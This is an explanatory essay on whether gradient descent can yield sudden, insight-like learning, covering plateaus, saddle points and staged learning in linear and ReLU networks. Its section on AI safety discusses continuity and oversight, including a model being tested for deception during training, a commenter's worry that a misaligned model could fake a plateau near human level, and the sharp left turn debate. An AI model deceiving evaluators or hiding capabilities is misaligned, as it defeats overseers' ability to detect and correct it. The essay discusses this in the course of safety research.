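# Can gradient descent produce sudden insight-like learning, or only gradual incremental updates?

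## What does gradient descent do, and what would count as a sudden insight?

Gradient descent is the standard method for training artificial neural networks, the programs behind modern language models and image generators. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers. Gradient descent changes those numbers slightly, over thousands or millions of repetitions, to bring the formula's outputs closer to the right ones. The network gains all its abilities through these small changes, without anyone writing in the solution.

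Human learning is not always gradual. People sometimes make no progress on a problem for a long time and then see the answer all at once. Psychologists call this insight, and many of them have treated it as a different kind of learning from slow improvement through practice. Whether small corrections could produce anything like it depends partly on mathematics and partly on what "sudden" and "insight" mean, since each word has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

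### Weights, loss and the update rule

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights, and θ stands for the list of them. The loss, L(θ), is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are with those weights. *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (Maleknia and Sato, 2026) uses a typical loss, which is half the average squared distance between the network's output and the right answer across the training examples. The halving only simplifies the algebra.

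The gradient, ∇L(θ), is a list of slopes. For each weight it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone went up slightly. Moving against the gradient lowers the loss fastest, at least over a short distance, and this gives the update rule, which is the whole algorithm:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here t counts the steps, and η (eta) is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move for a given slope.

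A toy network with two weights multiplies its input by w and then by v. Its only training example has input 1 and right answer 1, so the loss is ½(vw − 1)². If both weights start at 0.1, the output is 0.01 and the loss is about 0.490. The slope for v is (vw − 1) × w, or −0.99 × 0.1 = −0.099, and the slope for w is the same. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises each weight by 0.0099, to 0.1099. The output is now about 0.012 and the loss about 0.488. The computer then works out the slopes at the new point and takes another step.

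The gradient descent rule uses only the slope at the current weights, not the loss at distant weights. Maleknia and Sato note that if the learning rate is small enough, every step lowers the loss until the slope reaches zero.

Calculating the slope over all the data at every step would take too much compute, so most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, write an SGD step as the ordinary step plus an error term, the difference between the batch's slope and the true one. This batch noise averages out to zero, and its variance is inversely proportional to the batch size, so a batch four times as large halves the typical error. The noise makes the weights jitter, and any single step may well raise the loss.

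A low loss on the training examples does not guarantee good answers on new ones. A network can fit chance patterns in its training data, which is called overfitting, so researchers also measure its performance on examples not used in training.

### The loss landscape

If a network had only two weights, we could draw its loss as a landscape, with the weights as map coordinates and the loss as height. Real networks often have billions of weights, and the landscape has a dimension for each one, so intuitions from actual hills are only partly reliable. At a point that looks like the bottom of a pit in two dimensions, the loss may still decrease along a third.

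A basin is the set of starting points whose downhill paths end at the same low point. A barrier is a region of higher loss that every path between two solutions must cross. Furman and colleagues measure a barrier's height as the lowest loss on the basin's edge minus the loss at the bottom. If the loss is 0.3 at the bottom and 0.5 at the lowest point on the edge, the barrier is 0.2 high, and gradient descent with tiny steps and no noise will never cross it.

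A saddle point is a point where the slope is zero but the loss still falls in at least one direction. The toy network has one at v = w = 0, where the loss falls if both weights increase together and rises if one increases while the other decreases. Gradient descent would never move if it started exactly at zero, and it moves only slowly from 0.1, as the worked step showed.

Some saddles are much flatter than others. At what Furman and colleagues call a strict saddle, such as the toy network's, the loss falls with the square of the distance moved in the best direction. At a degenerate saddle, it may fall only with a higher power. For a move of 0.1, the square is 0.01 and the sixth power is 0.000001, so the way down from a degenerate saddle can be almost flat.

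A plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss barely changes. Maleknia and Sato write that the gradient typically stays close to zero for a long period and then suddenly grows. They consider the general causes unclear, though earlier work on one kind of small network found that plateaus may occur because the weights drift towards settings at which a smaller network could compute the same function.

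Plateaus and barriers are easy to confuse because the graph of loss against time can be flat in both cases. Near a saddle, the weights can still move downhill, but the slope is slight. Behind a barrier, no downhill path leads out, so the loss has to rise before it can fall further. A flat stretch followed by a sharp drop is not enough to show which of these happened.

### Two definitions of insight

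The scientific study of insight goes back to the Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century. As *Gestalt's Perspective on Insight* recounts, they rejected the view that people solve problems only by extending old associations through trial and error. Their best-known case is a chimpanzee that could not reach some bananas until it saw the crates in its cage as something it could stack into a staircase.

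*Tulving's (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited* describes a puzzle in which a gardener has to plant four trees so that each is the same distance from each of the others. Most people picture a flat garden, where this is impossible because the first three trees form an equilateral triangle that leaves no place for the fourth. The solver has to picture the garden in three dimensions and put the fourth tree on a small hill. This suggests defining insight by its mechanism, as what happens when a learner represents the problem in a new way and the solution follows from the new representation. Psychologists call this change in representation restructuring.

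The other definition is behavioural. In *Abrupt and Spontaneous Strategy Switches Emerge in Simple Regularised Neural Networks*, Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024) list three observable signs of insight: performance improves abruptly, the improvement comes after a delay that varies unpredictably between learners, and only some learners improve this way, while others improve gradually or not at all. They deliberately leave out subjective experience, which lets them apply the same test to people and networks.

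These definitions need not pick out the same events. *Unveiling the Aha! moment* (Doulfoukar, Pezzulo and Stuyck, 2026) cites studies in which people restructured a problem without doing so suddenly, and others arguing that some "Aha!" experiences involve no restructuring. So a sudden improvement is at best indirect evidence of a new representation, in both humans and machines.

*Insights into conscious cognitive information processing* reports that classic and contemporary definitions of insight tend to contrast it with incremental trial-and-error learning. Read strictly, these definitions exclude gradient descent before anyone runs an experiment, because gradient descent is incremental by construction. A more interesting question is whether an incremental rule can produce insight-like behaviour, and whether the network's internal representation changes in kind when it does.

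### Four things that can be sudden

In plain gradient descent, the length of a step is the learning rate times the steepness of the loss, so with a fixed learning rate the weights move faster only where the loss is steeper. In the toy network, one step moves each weight by 0.0099 from a starting value of 0.1, and would move it by 0.0357 from a value of 0.7. The second step is more than three times as long but still small. A jump in the weights requires a very steep slope or a large learning rate.

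However, distance between weights is a poor guide to difference in the function the network computes. The toy network gives exactly the same outputs with v = 2 and w = 0.5 as with v = 0.5 and w = 2. Larger networks have the same property. Maleknia and Sato point out that swapping two of a network's internal units, along with their connections, leaves its function unchanged. A small change in the weights can also change the function a lot. If v is 100, moving w from 0 to 0.01 takes the output from 0 to 1.

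A test score can jump even when the network improves smoothly, because many tests mark each answer simply right or wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows that if an underlying quantity rises steadily and the test reports only whether it has passed a threshold, the result switches from 0 to 1 at one point. Grokking, a sharp rise in accuracy on unseen examples long after the network has fitted its training examples, is a change in a score. Scores can also hide sudden changes. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) follows the loss on individual examples and finds groups of them that improve abruptly and together, while the total loss stays smooth because it averages over many such groups with different timing.

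Finally, an answer can arrive suddenly while a trained model works on one problem. The weights are fixed by then, so this is not a step of gradient descent, though training may have made it possible. Many current language models write out their working, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, define an "Aha!" moment as a point in that working where the model abandons its first strategy for a qualitatively different one that improves its performance. Their formal definition depends on the history of training, because it compares checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. All earlier checkpoints must have mostly failed on the problem and rarely changed strategy. At the checkpoint in question, attempts that change strategy must succeed clearly more often than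 attempts overall.

### Training time and model size

A graph of sudden improvement also needs a horizontal axis, which people often leave unstated. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, complain that people use "learning curve" for graphs of performance against either training steps or the amount of training data. They reserve "training curve" for the graph over steps. The axis can also be model size, usually measured as the number of weights.

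Only a sharp rise over training time bears directly on whether gradient descent's small steps can produce a sudden change. A training curve follows one network, so a sharp rise in it reflects a change in that network during training. A graph over model size compares separate networks, each trained from its own random start. Suppose models with up to a billion weights fail a test and a model with ten billion passes. No single network went through that change, and the large model may have acquired the skill slowly over its whole training. Researchers use the phrase "emergent ability" for skills that stay near chance level and then rise sharply with either training time or model size.

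### One run, gradual and sudden

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) shows, in a small experiment, that learning can be sudden in one sense but not in another. The experiment uses a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer turns each item of a sequence into a list of numbers and passes the lists through one or more blocks. In each block, attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes how much one position should draw from each of the others. A small network then updates the list at each position separately.

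Gopalani and Hu trained a transformer with one block and one head on rows of sixteen numbers. The network had to copy the first number and then give the sum of each neighbouring pair, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. For an input that begins 3, 5, 16, the output should begin 3, 8, 4. Every training step used 256 fresh sequences, so there was no fixed training set to memorise.

The loss fell at first, hardly moved between about step 50 and step 150, and then dropped sharply while accuracy shot up. Judged by loss and accuracy, this plateau followed by sudden improvement is abrupt learning.

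In the same run, Gopalani and Hu also measured the share of the head's attention that went to the positions it should use, which for each sum are the two numbers being added. That share rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, more gradually than the loss fell, and it was already rising during the plateau. By around step 50 the network mostly repeated itself, with about four in five outputs equal to the next one, and this repetition decreased while the loss was still almost flat. The network was trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that keeps each weight's change per step to roughly the learning rate, here a constant 0.0001, so no weight made a large jump in a single step.

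So the run's score changed suddenly, while its weights and attention changed gradually. The sudden change in the loss curve was real, since the network could not do the sums at step 150 and could do them soon afterwards. Gopalani and Hu could draw the attention curve only because they knew in advance which positions a finished solution would use, which the loss curve does not require. Counting repeated outputs does not require that knowledge either, but someone has to think of counting them.

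## Why would small steps be unable to reach a distant solution?

Gopalani and Hu's network learned to do its sums within a short stretch of training, although no weight moved far in any one step. A common argument says that small steps can only take a network so far. It runs like this:

1. Each update changes the weights only slightly.
2. Each update depends only on the slope at the present weights.
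3. The better solution is far away, and either a barrier lies in between or nothing in the present slope points towards it.
4. So gradient descent refines the solution it has and never leaps to another.

Suppose a network labels any photograph with a lot of green grass "cow". Small changes to the weights can make the network better at measuring green. Recognising the animal's shape would take different internal machinery, and a half-built version of that machinery might not lower the loss at all.

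People often compare gradient descent with biological evolution, which also works by small changes to what already exists. In a giraffe, the nerve to the larynx runs from the brain down to the chest and back up the neck, because evolution modified an older layout instead of replacing it. Some argue that gradient descent's reliance on small local improvements is the main obstacle to more capable AI. But performance has improved smoothly and predictably as networks have grown, and we would expect erratic improvement if they kept getting stuck in poor solutions. Defenders of the argument could reply that the solutions are good enough but still far from the best. That is hard to test because nobody knows how good the best solution would be.

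### How much one step can change

One step moves the weights a distance of η‖∇L‖, where η is the learning rate and ‖∇L‖ is the overall steepness of the loss. Over a short distance, the loss falls by roughly the steepness times the distance, so one step lowers it by about η‖∇L‖². In the toy network with both weights at 0.1, the steepness is 0.14 and the learning rate is 0.1. The weights move 0.014 in total, so the loss should fall by about 0.0020, and it actually falls by 0.0021.

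The estimate is inaccurate if the slope changes a lot during a step. To limit this change, mathematicians assume that the loss is smooth, meaning that moving the weights a distance d changes the gradient by at most βd, for some fixed number β (beta). If the learning rate η is at most 1/β, the gradient descent lemma in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) guarantees that the loss falls by at least half of η‖∇L‖². For the same learning rates, a bound in *Better Theory for SGD in the Nonconvex World* (2020) implies that it falls by at most 2.5 times η‖∇L‖². So unless the loss is very steep, a step with a small learning rate cannot lower it much.

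Many such steps can still cover a long distance. *Learning with Gradient Descent and Weakly Convex Losses* (2021) uses an inequality that links the lengths of the single steps to the distance between start and finish. Combining it with the guaranteed fall per step gives a speed limit:

distance from the start ≤ √(2 × η × number of steps × total fall in loss)

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a total fall in loss of 0.5, the weights can move at most 3.2 from their starting point in 100 steps, and at most 32 in 10,000. For the toy network, the nearest solution, v = w = 1, is 1.27 from the start, so reaching it takes at least 17 steps. A solution can therefore be too far away to reach in a short run, but small steps alone don't make it permanently unreachable.

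Tiny changes to each weight can also add up to a fairly large step. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.0001, a network of a billion weights can move a Euclidean distance of about 3.2 in one step. If most of those changes push an output the same way, the output may change a good deal.

Small steps can still improve the network unevenly over a run, because the amount the loss falls at each step depends on the square of the steepness. In the toy network, a step from 0.7 lowers the loss about 12 times as much as a step from 0.1.

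The intuition that learning is gradual is right for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have no barriers or saddle points. In *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?*, Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani (2025) proved that on a β-smooth convex loss, with a learning rate of up to 1.75/β, no step lowers the loss by more than the step before it. A plateau followed by a sharp drop is then impossible. Their simplest example is the loss x², starting from x = 3 with a learning rate of 0.1. The first step lowers the loss by 3.24, the second by 2.07, and later drops keep shrinking. With a learning rate between 1.75/β and 2/β, the loss still falls at every step, but a later step can lower it more than an earlier one.

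Barzilai and colleagues note that no such guarantee is possible for losses that are not convex. Gradient descent that starts near the top of a smooth hill speeds up as it goes down. Even the toy network's loss has a saddle point, so it is not convex. Small updates therefore don't guarantee gradual learning, even in a network with two weights.

Behaviour can also change abruptly in a step where the model hardly learns anything, if two actions have nearly equal scores. For example, a model might score two possible actions at 0.501 and 0.499 and always take the higher one. An update that lowers the first score by 0.002 and raises the second by the same amount would reverse its choice.

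### Barriers and missing signals

The argument also claims that the updates use only local information, which is true of plain gradient descent. *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation* (2025) contrasts a "myopic" rule, which optimises only the next small update, with a farsighted one that would optimise the whole sequence of future updates. Common variants of gradient descent add momentum, which carries over part of the previous update. Each update then depends on earlier gradients as well as the current one, but still uses no information about the loss further ahead.

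Gradient descent chooses each step using only the local slope of the loss. Whether this keeps it from reaching a better solution depends on the loss between the current weights and that solution. The argument that it does has two versions, which require different evidence.

In the barrier version, the network sits in a basin and every way out goes uphill. This version is close to a theorem for plain gradient descent. If the learning rate is at most 1/β, the guaranteed decrease in loss also holds for any shorter step in the same direction, so the loss falls throughout each step and the weights cannot jump over a barrier.

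However, the proof requires a small learning rate and the exact slope, and most training estimates the slope from random batches. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) states that gradient descent on all the data often gets trapped in a local minimum, the bottom of a basin that is not the lowest one, and that the noise from small batches often improves the search.

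*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, applies the barrier version to today's language models. Gwern argues that ordinary training settles into the nearest local minimum, where the network has memorised much of its data and picked up statistical shortcuts, while the right algorithm lies far away in the landscape. The essay proposes training far larger networks on little data, alternating high learning rates that dislodge the weights with low ones that consolidate the gains. Gwern rates the whole proposal "unlikely".

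When the signal is missing, a downhill path may exist, but the slope at the present weights is too weak or too erratic to lead the network along it. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves one such case, in which the slope becomes exponentially small as the problem grows if every training example starts far from the goal. More training does not help plain gradient descent behind a barrier, but it helps with a weak slope, at least in principle. If the slope is exponentially small, though, training can take exponentially long.

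*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a small example of what looks like a missing signal. The task is to separate points on a ring from points in the disk it surrounds, using a single weighted sum of each point's coordinates. An exhaustive search over directions and thresholds found a rule with 74% accuracy. After 2,000 passes through the data, gradient descent ended at 50%, which is chance. The points lie almost symmetrically around the centre, so their effects on the weights nearly cancel, and the weights shrank to almost nothing.

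This is weak evidence that small steps cannot reach a distant solution. Training lowers the loss rather than the number of wrong answers, and the usual losses for such a simple model are convex. With such a loss, gradient descent probably ended close to the lowest possible value, and the 74% rule was better only in accuracy, which gradient descent was not optimizing. The textbook's own remedy is to give the model more than one weighted sum, not to improve the search.

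The most sweeping recent criticism comes from Yom (2026), who concludes in *Greedy dynamical meta-learning* that gradient descent is unfit to produce systems that learn. The argument concerns systems that keep changing as they run. In a chaotic system, the effect of a small early change grows exponentially, so the slope of a late result with respect to an early setting becomes enormous and useless. If the effect grows by 10% per time step, it is about 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. Yom demonstrates this with a rule that repeatedly stretches and folds a line. An exact formula gives the best way to adjust the rule's two settings. Slopes calculated back through many time steps grew towards infinity, while trying slightly different settings and averaging the results converged on the right answer.

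These time steps are part of the system's own operation, not training updates, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training has a similar horizon. Yom also calculates that, without slopes, the gain from a well-chosen random step shrinks in proportion to the number of weights, which Yom considers unworkable for a billion-weight model. Gradient descent may miss distant solutions, but random trial and error is far worse for networks of that size.

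These critics give surprisingly little support to the barrier version. Yom concedes that large networks seem to have little trouble with local minima, and *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* relies on very large networks having smooth paths between distant solutions. As for signals, *The New Associationism* (2026) points out that gradient descent's success with images and language shows that, for those problems, scoring a network on one example at a time gives enough information to guide the search. Nobody could have deduced that from the update rule, and it need not hold for other problems.

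### Continuity as a safety argument

The size of the steps matters to AI safety researchers because, if a dangerous ability cannot appear in a single step, people may be able to catch it while it is still weak. *Continuity Assumptions*, a 2022 post by Jan Kulveit, develops this idea and separates true discontinuities from "steep bits", where a quantity rises very fast but still passes through every value in between.

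Kulveit's example is a large model whose developers constantly test it on a set of deception tasks during training. If progress is continuous, the model does not go from being really bad at deception to killing everyone in one training step. At some point in between, it tries to deceive and does it badly. Researchers could then study the model, try out remedies on it and halt the training if necessary. Kulveit adds that continuity does not imply safety, and that some problems may even be harder if progress is continuous.

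The one-step bounds only partly support this, because they limit the change in the overall loss, and a small change there can hide a jump in a rare skill. For example, the average loss could fall by 0.001 because the loss on one example in a thousand fell by 1.

*Grouped Loss may disfavor discontinuous capabilities*, a 2022 post by Adam Jermyn, proposes changing the loss to prevent this. The method would group training examples by skill, sum the loss in each group, and add the squares of these sums. Squaring makes the weakest skill count most. If two groups have losses of 3 and 1, lowering the first by 0.1 reduces the total by 0.59, while lowering the second by 0.1 reduces it by 0.19. Jermyn hoped that skills would then improve at similar rates and dangerous ones would be easier to notice, but he offered no experiment. Someone would also have to foresee the dangerous skills or find a way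 to group examples automatically, for instance by how similar their gradients are. One commenter worried that the method might merely suppress a skill, which further training on ordinary data could quickly unlock.

The main objection to Kulveit's argument is that continuous progress can still be very fast. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, asked readers of *Continuity Assumptions* to imagine a new algorithm that takes a network from random weights to the level of a preschooler in 24 hours, and to superintelligence in the next 24. This would count as continuous, but Byrnes thought it would bring none of the promised benefits. Kulveit replied that the developers would still be choosing to train past human level, and that with fast enough oversight they should notice and stop. Another commenter doubted they would notice, since a misaligned model might be able to fake a plateau near human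 level.

Even with small steps, a skill can seem to appear suddenly if thousands of steps pass between tests. If a skill takes 500 steps to develop and the developers test for it every 5,000, they have about a one in ten chance of seeing it partly formed. Otherwise, one test finds a model without the skill and the next finds a model that has it. Kulveit's argument requires that the skill develop slowly relative to how often developers test for it, which small gradient steps do not guarantee.

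A related dispute concerns the "sharp left turn", a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not. Some who expect it point to human evolution, which slowly built brains that then advanced much faster than evolution itself. By analogy, SGD might build an inner learner that gains abilities faster than SGD could add them.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) rejects the analogy between human evolution and AI training. A brain making two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, all between one evolutionary step and the next, and death then erases the results. Pope argues that human progress sped up sharply because culture let people pass on some of what they had learned, not because human learning suddenly became much better within a few evolutionary steps.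 AI training has no comparable loss of learning that could be fixed to produce a similar jump. Pope still considers rapid progress possible by other routes, such as AIs doing AI research.

Byrnes agrees that evolution is too different from AI training to be a good guide. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a 2025 review, he compares training with a person's learning over one lifetime. He allows that AI might acquire open-ended learning, the ability to keep making and building on its own discoveries, within a single training run with a better algorithm, though he thinks a more gradual change is more likely. Even if it happened within a single run, the change would be spread over the run's many updates.

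The same review quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is well known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, on why gradient descent would favour general reasoning. He argues that when a model forms beliefs in a faulty way, it makes wrong predictions, and a gradient descent update corrects the fault. If he is right, the local signal points towards a very general ability, contrary to what the missing-signal version assumes.

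### The facts each premise needs

Whether an update is small depends on the learning rate, how steep the loss becomes during training, and how much a given change in the weights can alter the network's behavior. Whether it uses only the current slope depends on the training method, though batch noise or large steps may also move the weights in ways the exact slope would not.

The barrier version depends on whether barriers separate the solutions that large networks find from better ones, and on how high those barriers are compared with the noise. The missing-signal version depends on how quickly the slope weakens as a problem gets harder, and on whether the training data contain easier cases that strengthen it.

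## How can many small steps add up to a sudden change?

A slope that grows as the network improves is enough to produce a long wait followed by a fast improvement, without a barrier, noise or an unusually large step. The toy network from earlier, which multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, behaves this way, and its equations have an exact solution. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked it out in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* as a step towards a theory of larger networks.

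### Two weights multiplied together

Call the weights w₁ and w₂, their product a, and the right answer s. For an input of 1, the output is a and the loss is ½(s − a)². The slope for w₁ is −w₂(s − a), so gradient descent changes w₁ at the rate w₂(s − a). In the same way, it changes w₂ at the rate w₁(s − a). If t stands for the number of steps times the learning rate, and the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, the product changes at the rate

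da/dt = (w₁² + w₂²)(s − a)

Two positive weights that start equal stay equal. Each square is then just a, which gives

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow near a = 0 because the slope for each weight contains the other weight as a factor, and both are tiny. It is slow again near a = s because little error remains. In between it is fast, and fastest at the halfway point. From a starting value a₀, the output follows an S-shaped curve:

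a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

A model with a single weight, by contrast, changes its output at the rate s − a, so it improves fastest on the first step, when the error is largest, and then slows down.

With s = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the formulas give these step counts:

| Model | Reaches 10% of the target | Reaches 90% of the target |
|---|---|---|
| One weight, starting at 0 | about step 11 | about step 230 |
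| Two weights, a₀ = 0.001 | about step 235 | about step 455 |
| Two weights, a₀ = 0.000001 | about step 581 | about step 801 |

The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 220 steps in every row, so the second weight delays the rise without making it faster. The two-weight network, whose learning curve looks sudden, never changes its output by more than about 0.005 in one step, while the one-weight model changes its output by 0.01 on its first step.

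Making a₀ a thousand times smaller adds about 345 steps to the wait each time, so the wait grows with the logarithm of 1/a₀. The rise stays the same length, so it looks more sudden when the wait is longer. If a₀ were 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the wait would last about 11,400 steps, and the same 220-step rise would look almost vertical on a graph of the whole run.

The network also changes during the plateau. While a is small, it grows by about 2% per step and doubles every 35 steps or so. This growth barely affects the loss at first. When a doubles from 0.001 to 0.002, the loss only falls from 0.499 to 0.498. The missing-signal version of the argument against gradient descent depends on a weak slope staying weak, but in this network, following the initially weak slope makes it stronger.

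### The starting weights

The starting loss alone doesn't determine how long the plateau lasts. Suppose w₁ starts at 1 and w₂ at 0.001. The output is 0.001, so the output and the loss are the same as in the second row of the table. But the first step now raises the output by about 0.01 instead of 0.00002, and there is no plateau, because a plateau requires both weights to be small. Saxe and colleagues point out that w₁² − w₂² stays constant throughout this kind of training. If one weight starts large and the other small, the sum of squares in the growth equation can therefore never get close to zero.

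A third weight in the chain makes the wait far longer, because each weight's slope then contains the product of two other small weights. If all three start at 0.001, with the same target and learning rate, the output reaches 10% of the target at about step 99,800 and 90% at about step 100,000. Two weights that start at 0.001 need only 581 steps to reach 10%. The wait with three weights grows in proportion to 1 divided by the starting weight, whereas with two it grows only with the logarithm of that quantity.

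This might suggest that very deep networks should hardly learn at all. Saxe and colleagues found that they can, if they start well. With certain starting weights, such as random matrices that preserve the length of the signal passing through them, the learning time of a deep linear network does not grow with its depth. A plateau of this kind is therefore partly a consequence of how someone chose to start the network, and not a fixed property of the task. (The small networks in which Löwe and colleagues studied abrupt strategy switches also multiply learned numbers together.)

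### Features that arrive in turn

A real task involves learning more than one thing. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, used a small example with four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The network receives an item and has to predict its properties, such as whether it can move, fly or swim, or has bark or petals.

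Their network is linear, meaning that each of its two layers of weights only takes weighted sums. Two such layers can't compute anything that one couldn't, but they learn differently, for the same reason that two multiplied weights learn differently from one.

The singular value decomposition, a standard piece of algebra, splits the associations between items and properties into separate patterns. One pattern distinguishes animals from plants, another birds from fish, and another flowers from trees. Each has a strength s that reflects how much of the data it explains, and the animal-plant pattern is stronger than the finer ones. If the network starts from small weights that line up with these patterns, it learns each pattern along a separate S-curve, with that pattern's s as the target. Learning a pattern takes time roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns broad distinctions before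 fine ones.

How clearly the stages separate depends on the starting weights. Suppose a network learns two patterns with strengths 1 and 0.5, again with a learning rate of 0.01. If both start at 0.001, the weaker one reaches 10% of its target at about step 402, before the stronger one reaches 90% at step 455, so the two rises overlap. If both start at 0.000001, the stronger one reaches 90% by step 801 and the weaker one doesn't reach 10% until about step 1,093, so the loss curve has a plateau in the middle as well as at the start. A one-layer network doesn't learn in separate stages, because it approaches all its targets at the same relative speed.

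Learning in stages also produces temporary mistakes. When the network can tell animals from plants but not yet birds from fish, it predicts to some extent that a salmon can fly, because some animals can. That prediction gets worse before it gets better, even though the overall loss falls throughout. Saxe and colleagues compare this to young children who believe that worms have bones. They also prove that the one-layer network never makes such errors.

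It is less certain how much of this applies to ordinary networks. In an earlier simulation, a nonlinear network trained on plants and animals learned distinctions in the same order. The 2013 study found that the linear formula roughly matched a nonlinear network on one hierarchical task, but cautioned that the match probably depends on the problem.

The exact solution also assumes that the weights already line up with the patterns in the data, which random weights don't. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, analysed a case where one layer starts at zero and the other in random directions. They found that the weights first line up quickly, in a time that does not depend on how small they start, while the loss stays at its initial value. The patterns grow large enough to affect the loss only afterwards. The network then stays near one saddle point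 after another, each for a time that grows with the logarithm of 1 over the starting scale, and moves between them in a time that does not grow as the starting scale shrinks. Both times scale as they do in the two-weight network, but the process repeats for each pattern.

Saxe and colleagues note that in these linear networks, every point where the slope is zero is either a best possible solution or unstable. The final solution may be far from the starting weights, but a downhill route leads there with no barrier to cross.

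### Small networks inside large ones

This account depends on patterns in a linear network, and most networks are not linear. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) offer a more general version in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They describe a network by its number of units. A unit is a neuron in an ordinary network, a kernel (a small filter that slides across the input) in a convolutional one, and an attention head in a transformer's attention layer.

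The best possible network with one unit may not be able to solve the whole task, but no small change to its weights improves it, so the slope of its loss is zero. One way to build a two-unit network that computes exactly the same thing is to copy the unit and divide its outgoing weight between the copies. Another is to add a unit whose weights are all zero, provided that such a unit outputs nothing. Zhang and colleagues prove that the slope is still zero in the wider network.

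Adding a second unit to a one-unit network gives the weights new directions to move in, and under mild conditions at least one of them lowers the loss, so the one-unit optimum becomes a saddle point of the two-unit network. In the same way, the best two-unit network becomes a saddle point of a three-unit network, and so on. A wide network's loss landscape therefore contains a series of saddles, each corresponding to the best that some smaller network could do.

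Training can follow paths between these saddles because a wide network can keep behaving like a narrower one as it trains. Two units with identical weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical. A unit with zero weights also stays at zero if it outputs nothing. In either case, training never leaves the set of weights with that property, which mathematicians call an invariant manifold. If a small nudge at the one-unit saddle brings a second unit into use, the network then trains like a two-unit network until it reaches the best two-unit solution, which is the next saddle.

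Random starting weights almost never lie exactly on one of these paths. For example, Maleknia and Sato show that neurons that start perfectly synchronised can never separate, but the chance of drawing such a start is zero. Training can still stay close to a path if one part of the network grows much faster than the rest. Zhang and colleagues identify two ways this can happen.

Linear networks learn stronger patterns in the data faster. Near zero, the weights for a pattern of strength s grow roughly as e^(st), where t is training time. If two patterns start at 0.001 and one is twice as strong as the other, the weaker one is only at about 0.03 when the stronger one reaches 1. The weights of all the units then point mostly along the stronger pattern, so together the units act like a single unit.

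In a simplified attention layer, the sudden change comes from small differences in the starting weights. Each head grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its current size, which one paper illustrates with the equation dv/dt = v². If one head starts at 0.001 and another at 0.0009, the smaller one is only at about 0.009 when the larger one reaches 1, so a lead of about a tenth has grown to more than a hundredfold. One head becomes active while the others remain close to zero, and later the same thing happens among the remaining heads.

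Each sudden drop then occurs when the network starts using one or a few more units. Depending on the architecture, this means one more pattern, kernel, attention head, or bend in the function the network computes. This also explains why the early solutions are simple, since a small network could have expressed them.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) follow one such transition in detail in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*. A ReLU neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Two of these neurons are trained to imitate two fixed ones, whose weights point in different directions at most 90 degrees apart. Starting from small weights, both trained neurons first turn towards the average of the two target directions, because the average gives the stronger signal. For a while they act as one neuron, then they separate and each moves towards its own target.

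The network can look nearly trained on the middle plateau, even though it hasn't yet distinguished the two targets. If the targets are at right angles, the loss there is about 13% of its starting value, according to Li and colleagues' formulas. The remaining slope comes from the difference between the targets, which gives a weaker signal at the start than their average does. Li and colleagues prove that every point with zero slope is either a saddle or a perfect solution, as long as neither neuron's weights are all zero. They also show that, for a particular kind of starting weights, the time to leave the saddle grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Their results assume normally distributed inputs and an exact average over all of them, so they leave out batch noise, which could also push the weights off a saddle.

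### When the theory predicts smooth learning

Zhang and colleagues give two conditions for learning in stages. The starting weights must be close to those of an effectively smaller network, one too small to solve the task. When the network leaves a saddle, it must also stay close to a path that adds only a few units.

Large random starting weights usually fail the first condition. In simulations, raising the starting scale gradually shortened the plateaus. At intermediate scales, the network still learned simpler solutions first, but the steps were much fainter. Small weights are not strictly necessary, though. When linear networks started from large weights that already amounted to a narrow network, the loss dropped at once, then went through plateaus and further drops.

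The condition also fails if one unit is enough for the whole task. The two-weight network, for example, has a plateau and a rise but no intermediate solution to stop at.

The data also affect whether learning happens in stages. If all the patterns have equal strength, a linear network learns them together after a single initial plateau. The simplified attention layer still learns in stages, because its stages come from differences between heads. Adding more heads shortens its plateaus, because the heads' starting values are closer together, while adding neurons to a linear network makes little difference. Zhang and colleagues predicted these contrasts from the theory before confirming them in simulations, which is stronger evidence than fitting a curve they had already seen.

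Many small stages can also produce a smooth loss curve. Martin and colleagues considered linear networks in which the number of patterns grows with network size. The separate drops in loss merge, and learning moves continuously from the strongest patterns to the weakest. In the limit of very small starting weights, each pattern is still either fully learned or not learned at all at any given moment on the timescale of the whole run. The total loss is smooth because the separate improvements come at different times, as in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*.

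### How far the theory reaches

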